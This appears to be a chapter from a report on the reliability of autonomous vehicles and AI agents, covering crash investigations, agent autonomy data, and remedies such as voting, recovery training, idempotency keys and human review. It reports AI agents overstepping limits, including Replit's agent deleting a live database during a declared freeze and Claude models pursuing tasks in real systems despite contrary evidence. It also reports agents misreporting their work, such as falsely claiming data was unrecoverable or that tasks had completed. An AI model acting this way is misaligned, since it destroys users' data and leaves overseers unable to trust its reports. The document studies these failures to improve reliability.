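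In Anthropic's data from early 2026, people gave agents more autonomy, at least in software work. In Claude Code, its coding agent, the typical stretch of work between a user's messages lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th-percentile stretch grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%.

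Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They appear to move from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. This saves time but misses mistakes that don't look wrong while the agent is working. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

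Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, about one in 125, an agent that takes several hundred actions without review will probably take a few that nobody can undo.

### Uber in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Raji and Dobbe discuss this crash among others, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a detailed account of it in 2019.

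The car's sensors detected the pedestrian, Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change, it discarded her earlier positions and so lost the evidence that she was crossing the road. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but a rule meant to prevent false alarms delayed its response for another second.

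The damaging decision was to restart an object's track whenever its label changed. That works if labels are stable. The designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and the software did not check whether objects of any kind were moving into the car's path. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and the operator was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and also blamed Uber's poor management of safety risks.

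Uber's system was modular, and people had written the rules that failed. The interfaces between its modules greatly helped investigators, who could see each label and when it changed. The interfaces did not prevent the crash that killed Herzberg, because an interface can do that only if someone uses it to find the fault beforehand.

### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked them into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet.

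In its recall report, Cruise explained that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Moving out of traffic is often sensible after a side impact, but the decision to do so rested on the assumption that nobody was under the car, which the taxi did not check before it moved. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after a similar collision.

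In the recovery models described earlier, returning to a safe state has only benefits, but in this incident the attempt to reach one caused further injuries. A recovery manoeuvre is another sub-decision, and the system makes it when its assessment of the situation is most likely to be wrong.

### Waymo and the school buses

In autumn 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo taxi stop beside a school bus and then drive around it while children were getting off. Austin's school district counted about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses that school year, including several after the company updated its software. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December.

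In the Atlanta case, the car correctly stopped for the bus but then wrongly drove around it. Driving around a stationary vehicle that blocks the way is usually correct, so the car may have treated the bus as an ordinary obstacle once it had stopped. It needed a check that the reason for stopping had gone away. The Teslas that stopped at a red light and then drove through it seem to have lacked the same check.

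None of the Austin cases injured a child, so they do not appear in Waymo's comparison of injuries. A system can therefore have an excellent crash record and still break a rule meant to protect children.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. Although he had ordered a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. By Lemkin's account, the agent then reported that the data could not be restored, but a restore worked.

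When Lemkin asked for a reason, the agent replied that some queries had come back empty and that it had acted without permission. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with the agent assuming the database was empty and deleting it without checking again. The freeze was only text in the conversation, and no separate software enforced it. As with the renamed account, the set-up gave the agent more power than the task required. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would keep development databases separate from live ones.

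### Tests that were not simulations

Anthropic disclosed four incidents in 2026 in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation, but the test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. The models saw evidence that their surroundings were real but discounted it. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly, and found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

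In each case, the models carried on after the evidence had begun to contradict their instructions. The testers had assumed that the environment was closed, but nobody had confirmed this before the runs began. The models' part in the mistake resembles the failed runs in which agents did not act on contrary evidence in their input. Here the mistake affected people who had no part in the test.

### Rates and unnoticed failures

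Incident reports can show that a failure is possible, and sometimes how it happened, but estimating how common it is also requires a count of the occasions on which it could have happened. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Cruise had 50 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study, but nobody outside the company can tell whether that was many or few for the distance driven.

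Raw crash counts are easy to misread because FSD's mileage has grown rapidly and a system that was engaged did not necessarily cause the crash. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 crashes of Teslas with driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) traces further deaths through federal records that Tesla had partly redacted. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a woman inside, the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

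Trends are also hard to interpret. Motorhead (2026) argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a sharply critical analysis, that FSD's crashes have grown faster than its miles. City driving rose from 36% to 42% of those miles in about a year, which would increase the crash rate even if the software had not changed. But if city streets were three times as dangerous per mile as highways, the shift would raise the overall rate by only about 7%.

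Failures that nobody noticed are harder to account for. Two senators point out in a letter to NHTSA (Senator Markey's office, 2026) that federal crash data omit near-misses, traffic violations and cars that block emergency services. They add that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it to Tesla. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's own data may have led to under-reporting of some crashes. Cruise's first written report on the San Francisco crash left out the dragging.

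The most serious gap in incident records is probably unnoticed errors by software agents. If an agent drops one month from a ledger, the file still looks complete. Unless someone compares it with the original, the error will not appear in any incident record, and the company may count the job as a success. Crashes are easier to detect because they cause damage and usually have a witness, and Lemkin noticed the missing database almost at once.

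## Trials of remedies

A developer can try to make errors rarer, repair more of them, or keep them from becoming permanent. In the three-state model, this means lowering *q*, raising *r* or lowering *b*. With the earlier values of *r* = 0.25 and *b* = 0.05, one contaminated run in six fails permanently. Doubling *r* or halving *b* lowers that to one in eleven. Halving *q* leaves it at one in six but halves how often runs become contaminated. In the model, the three changes therefore reduce permanent failures by about the same amount, but in practice some have proved much easier to achieve than others.

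### Voting on every step

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking reduction in errors. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made all of them correctly. In earlier tests, reasoning models that worked through the whole puzzle alone did well only up to five or six disks, or at most 63 moves.

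MAKER gives each move to a separate call to a small model, gpt-4.1-mini. The model receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the new position. Because the prompt contains no other history, earlier mistakes cannot cause self-conditioning, the problem that reasoning fixed in the running-sum task. For each move, the system collects answers until one has three more votes than any other.

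Suppose each answer is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. The right answer is then the first to get *k* votes ahead with probability

*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*).

A model that is right 99% of the time has odds of 99 to 1. Requiring a three-vote lead raises the odds to 99³ to 1, or about 970,000 to 1. Over the whole puzzle, the formula gives these chances of a perfect run:

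| Required lead | Model right 99% of the time | Model right 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 2 votes | practically 0% | 35% |
| 3 votes | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | 98.9% | over 99.99% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times longer would need a lead one or two votes larger.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and for this puzzle they nearly were. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, it got no move wrong both times. In the full run, however, it repeatedly got a few moves wrong, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Roughly 10% of answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. The system therefore discarded overlong answers and badly formatted ones, which often came from confused reasoning.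 This hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

Voting makes errors more likely on any step that the model gets wrong more often than right. If *p* is 40%, requiring a three-vote lead lowers the chance of a correct move to 23%. One such step among the million would probably have ruined the run, and a trial on 10,000 random moves has about a 99% chance of missing it.

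Towers of Hanoi suits the method unusually well. Under the given strategy each position has one correct next move, so software can compare answers exactly. A few lines describe the whole state, the steps are all alike, and a wrong vote does no harm because no disk moves until the vote is over. (A short program also solves the puzzle perfectly. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, since they wanted to test whether models can carry out instructions reliably.)

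Most delegated work lacks some of these properties. Ten good replies to an angry customer will all be different, so a person or program has to judge which ones count as the same answer. The work may also be hard to divide. If one call made 1,000 moves with 99% accuracy on each, only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely correct, and the votes would almost never agree. Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the strategy and the division into steps, and leave open how far models can work these out for themselves. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, agents also voted on how to split the problem, with promising results.

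### Training agents to repair their mistakes

Two benchmarks from October 2026 measure recovery in computer-use agents, which operate a desktop through its screen, mouse and keyboard. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 619 failed runs by six models and identified the step that caused each failure. They then restored the computer to the moment of the error, or to a point 5 to 25 steps later, and let the same model continue. Claude Opus 4.8 completed the task from 23.7% of these starting points, GPT-5.5 from 21.7%, Kimi-K3 from 12%, and the other three models from less than 5%.

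These rates understate how often models would recover from ordinary errors, because every attempt starts from a point in a run that the model had already failed. The experiment is more useful for showing where recovery breaks down. The researchers repeated each attempt with a hint that something had gone wrong, and again with a hint about where. Across the three strongest models combined, success rose from 18% without a hint to 24% with the first hint and 37% with the second. The hint about where helped much more, but nearly two thirds of attempts still failed with it.

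Many of the tasks used several applications, such as a billing site, a text document and a social network. If an agent invents charges while reading the bills, correcting the final post does not correct the document. Without hints, agents returned to the application where the error began in only 33% of such cases. A hint about the location raised this to 93%, yet only about one in ten of the agents that returned completed the task. (Weak models account for most of these cases.)

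The agents could see only the 20 latest screenshots, and none recovered from 25 steps after the error. Hu and colleagues attribute this largely to losing the screenshot that showed the mistake. That is plausible, but their percentages imply only seven such cases for Claude Opus 4.8. Its success rate from 20 steps after the error was 18%, and at that rate it would fail all seven about a quarter of the time by chance.

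Hu and colleagues also trained a model to recover from errors. They joined simple desktop tasks into longer ones, let models fail at them, and restored the computer to a point after each error. A model then tried to repair the error, using increasingly specific hints, and software checked the result. The researchers kept the successful repairs as training data but removed the hints, so the trained model had to learn to find the error by itself. The method resembles DAgger but uses software instead of an expert.

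After training on 8,577 of these repairs, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B recovered from 10.33% of its failures, up from 0.35%, and its success on ordinary tasks rose from 9.2% to 24.5%. Training on a similar amount of text from successful runs raised ordinary success only to 13.8% and left recovery at 0.35%. This is good evidence that models do not learn to recover from errors by training on successful runs alone. Pomerleau found the same weakness in a network trained on careful driving. The model trained on repairs still never recovered 20 or more steps after an error.

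In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested the narrower skill of returning a computer to an earlier state. They took a successful run, led the agent off course partway through, and gave it a few steps to get back. They then replayed the rest of the original actions to check whether these still completed the task. The replay can reveal damage that a screenshot would not show, such as a changed settings file.

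Agents rarely tried to restore the earlier state unless told to. Explicitly instructing them to do so raised their success rate by about 18 percentage points on average. General-purpose models gained most, while models specially trained on computer tasks gained little, perhaps because they were trained mainly to move forward through a task.

The benefit for whole tasks was much less clear. With a recovery procedure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 70.3% to 71.8% and Qwen3.5-9B from 38.8% to 41.6%, but EvoCUA-32B fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. Each figure is an average of only two runs, and most of the changes are no larger than the variation between runs. A failed attempt to go back can also do harm. In one case, a terminal window covered the screen after the attempt, and the agent scrolled as if the font menu were still open.

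A separate agent can also diagnose a failed run and guide a new attempt. *CUADebug* (2026) reports that this improved recovery, and that repeated diagnosis produced results close to those with human diagnoses. The versions it compares differ in several ways, including where the new run starts, so the gain may not come from the diagnosis alone.

### What a second check adds

Agents need some outside evidence because their own reports of success are unreliable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a set of 1,750 coding runs in which one model submitted finished work every time, but an external check accepted only 44% of it.

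Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, planted defects in code and had an AI system review it twice to measure what the second pass adds. The two passes together found the defect in 18 of 24 trials. The second pass contributed three of these, so the first found 15 and missed nine. If the second pass had the same detection rate and its misses were independent of the first's, it would be expected to catch five or six of those nine rather than three. The sample was only eight cases, each run three times, so Kwon's comparison with a separate one-pass review, which found 14 of 24, was not statistically significant.

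Repeating a review can add nothing. In experiments from *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule, every time. Its detection rate for bugs that depended on specialist knowledge ranged from 0% to 100%. When one function interpolated a rate by the wrong method, all five reviews raised the same irrelevant concern about sorting and declared the function correct. Claude had no specification, and nothing in the code showed which method the business wanted.

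Tests and model judges fail in different ways. Tests run the code, so a persuasive explanation cannot change the result, but they cover only the behaviour somebody thought to test. A model judge can assess an email or a plan for which no test exists, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent. Rereading the environment shows whether a file or booking exists, regardless of what the agent assumed, so it is a good second check on the agent's reasoning, provided the environment is already up to date.

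### Retries that repeat an action

When an agent asks a payment service to charge a card and the connection times out, the charge may or may not have gone through. Trying again could charge the customer twice, and giving up could leave the bill unpaid. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) introduces LIMBO, a benchmark built around this problem, with six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, and a hidden record of every action that took effect.

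Rereading the environment helped with some faults but not others. If the action had taken effect and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models checked first and duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. If the request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing and tried again. If the network delivered one request twice, the action was duplicated in 74% of runs. There was no error message, so the agents had no reason to check. LIMBO creates these faults deliberately, so the percentages apply only once a fault has occurred.

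Better reasoning cannot solve the problem of delayed requests. A request that never arrived and one that will arrive in an hour look identical for the first hour. An agent that retries lost requests will therefore duplicate a delayed one if the delay is longer than the agent waits. Waiting works if the maximum delay is short and known. When every delay was 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking prevented duplicates in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour's wait gave the right result only 84% of the time.

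The established remedy is an *idempotency key*, an identifier that the agent sends with the request and repeats on every retry. The service carries out only one request per key. When Li let every service accept keys, agents used them in 98% of runs without further help, and the duplication rate across all the faults in that test fell from 28% to 4%. All the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key on a retry.

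Generating an idempotency key automatically can allow a retry to repeat an action. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute the key from the agent's name, the type of action, the content and the approximate time. But as Wang and colleagues point out, a language model writes each request afresh, so a retry may differ in wording from the original. An email with one changed sentence would get a new key, and the customer would receive both versions. Software around the agent can avoid this by assigning one key to each intended action and reusing it for every retry.

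Li also found that in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so a person who read only the report would have had little reason to investigate. Automatically repeating failed requests, as many programs do by default, lowered the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%.

### Checkpoints and limits on actions

Long jobs also need to survive crashes. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) gives the example of an agent that orders parts, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, and then waits three weeks for delivery. With *durable execution*, the system records the result of each step that involves the outside world. After a crash, the program runs again from the start but skips the steps already recorded.

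The program can still crash after placing an order and before recording it. Jarmak describes a solution in which the program first records what it is about to do and an identifier for the request. If it crashes, a replacement process finds the unfinished entry and resends the request with the same identifier, so a service that accepts such identifiers will not place a second order.

A checkpoint preserves the agent's mistakes along with its progress. If the agent chose the wrong supplier because it misread the request, restoring a state saved after that decision restores the wrong choice too. Restoring an earlier state helps only if something is different on the second attempt, such as the instructions or the evidence the agent sees. This is why a restored agent would have repeated the fault in more than half of the 95 failed runs discussed earlier. Wang and colleagues also cite work showing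 that agents restored under current frameworks can repeat payments they have already made.

Limits on actions reduce *b*, the rate at which errors become permanent. For example, an agent may have permission to draft an email but not to send it, or to change only a copy of a database, which somebody compares with the original before the copy goes live. The software has to enforce these limits. In Li's tests, agents repeated irreversible actions without checking in 9.6% of cases and reversible ones in 6.3%. The difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that agents take more care when they cannot undo an action.

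Jarmak similarly distinguishes advisory reviews from effective gates. A review that records a rejection but leaves the agent able to act is only advisory, as was the freeze that Replit's agent ignored. Backups also need protection. In a database incident that Jarmak discusses, a single failure could reach both the live data and the recovery data.

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions could add little work, since Anthropic estimates that they make up 0.8% of the total, but it is hard to know which actions they are. Renaming a chat account is easy to reverse, so it would probably have gone ahead without approval, yet the renamed account kept its new name because nobody noticed.

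### The cost of human review

People can review some cases and let the rest through without review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how much review this takes, using 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each of 16 AI systems gave an answer and a confidence rating, and answers below a chosen confidence level would go to a clinician.

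GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the questions correctly on its own and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. Reaching a target of 76% required review of 39.2% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 29.6% for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's confidence ratings better separated right answers from wrong ones. The published figures imply that about 84% of Sonnet 5's automatically accepted answers were correct, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's.

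Chatrath and colleagues chose each confidence level to reach 81% on half of the cases, then tested it on the other half. They aimed above the 76% target because a level that only just reached it might have missed it on new cases, which is why the review rates may seem high for a gain of three or four points. If cases were picked for review at random, about 48% would need review for either system to reach 81%. Confidence ratings therefore saved a good deal of work for Sonnet 5 and much less for GPT-5.4.

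Some systems' ratings were of little use for this purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro used just five different values, and it met the target only when every case was reviewed. At a higher target of 85%, every system needed review of more than 90% of cases.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, but no clinician reviewed any cases in the study. Under this assumption, no amount of review could raise reliability above 90%. If reviewers tended to miss the same difficult cases as the AI, more review would be needed than the study estimated.

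Experiments with people give some reason to doubt that assumption. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors in the long records of a computer-use agent, and could rely on the agent too much when its overall process looked reasonable. The researchers then designed an interface that gave an overview, with details on request. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate.

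Review can also fail at several points. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave programmers a coding agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed its checks, or code with a silent defect that passed them. They recorded where participants looked and what they clicked, and distinguished surface-level checking from evaluating the task itself, noticing the defect and fixing it. The silent defects matter most for long delegated work, because a failed test at least gives the reviewer a place to start.

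### Fixed workflows and free agents

In a fixed workflow, people decide the order of the steps and the model fills in limited parts of each. This restores some of the checkable interfaces that end-to-end systems remove. A workflow for the chat task could have included a directory search but no way to rename an account. MAKER is an extreme case, since its designers left the model only one small decision at a time.

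A workflow, however, can handle only the situations its designers anticipated. Prakash's purchasing agent may find that a supplier has raised the price after the order, asked a question or stopped replying. Writing a branch for every event soon becomes impractical, and a workflow that forces an unfamiliar case into the nearest branch will make its own mistakes. An agent without a fixed workflow can at least try to respond to what has happened.

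Advocates of free agents also expect stronger models to make much of the structure unnecessary, and Li's results partly support them. A software guard that checked the environment before each retry, and attached keys where services accepted them, raised the success rate of the weakest of four models from 59% to 76%. It left Claude Opus 5.5 at 77%, because that model already checked. When requests were delayed, the guard raised GPT-6 Sol's duplication rate from 50% to 71%. The model had been told that the guard would check, and it less often asked the human operator, who could have found out what had happened.

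But keys on every service also helped strong models. Under all four harnesses that Li tested, GPT-5.6 Sol duplicated actions in about 35% of the relevant runs without keys and in none with them. Without keys, the services could not recognise a repeated request, and better reasoning by the model could not have changed that. Structure that guides a model's reasoning will probably become less useful as models improve, while permissions, keys and tests that can block an action should remain useful. This is a reasonable expectation more than an established result, because Li's tasks were fairly short and the services were simulated.

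A better model could in principle replace voting. A model that errs once in a thousand moves has a 99.9% chance of completing the million-move puzzle if an answer needs a three-vote lead to be accepted. To match that without voting, a model would have to err only once in a billion moves, a millionfold improvement. If each doubling of METR's time horizon halved the errors per step, that would take 20 doublings, or six years at the recent pace. Voting achieves the same reliability now at about three times the cost, but only on tasks where the answers can be compared and the errors are independent.
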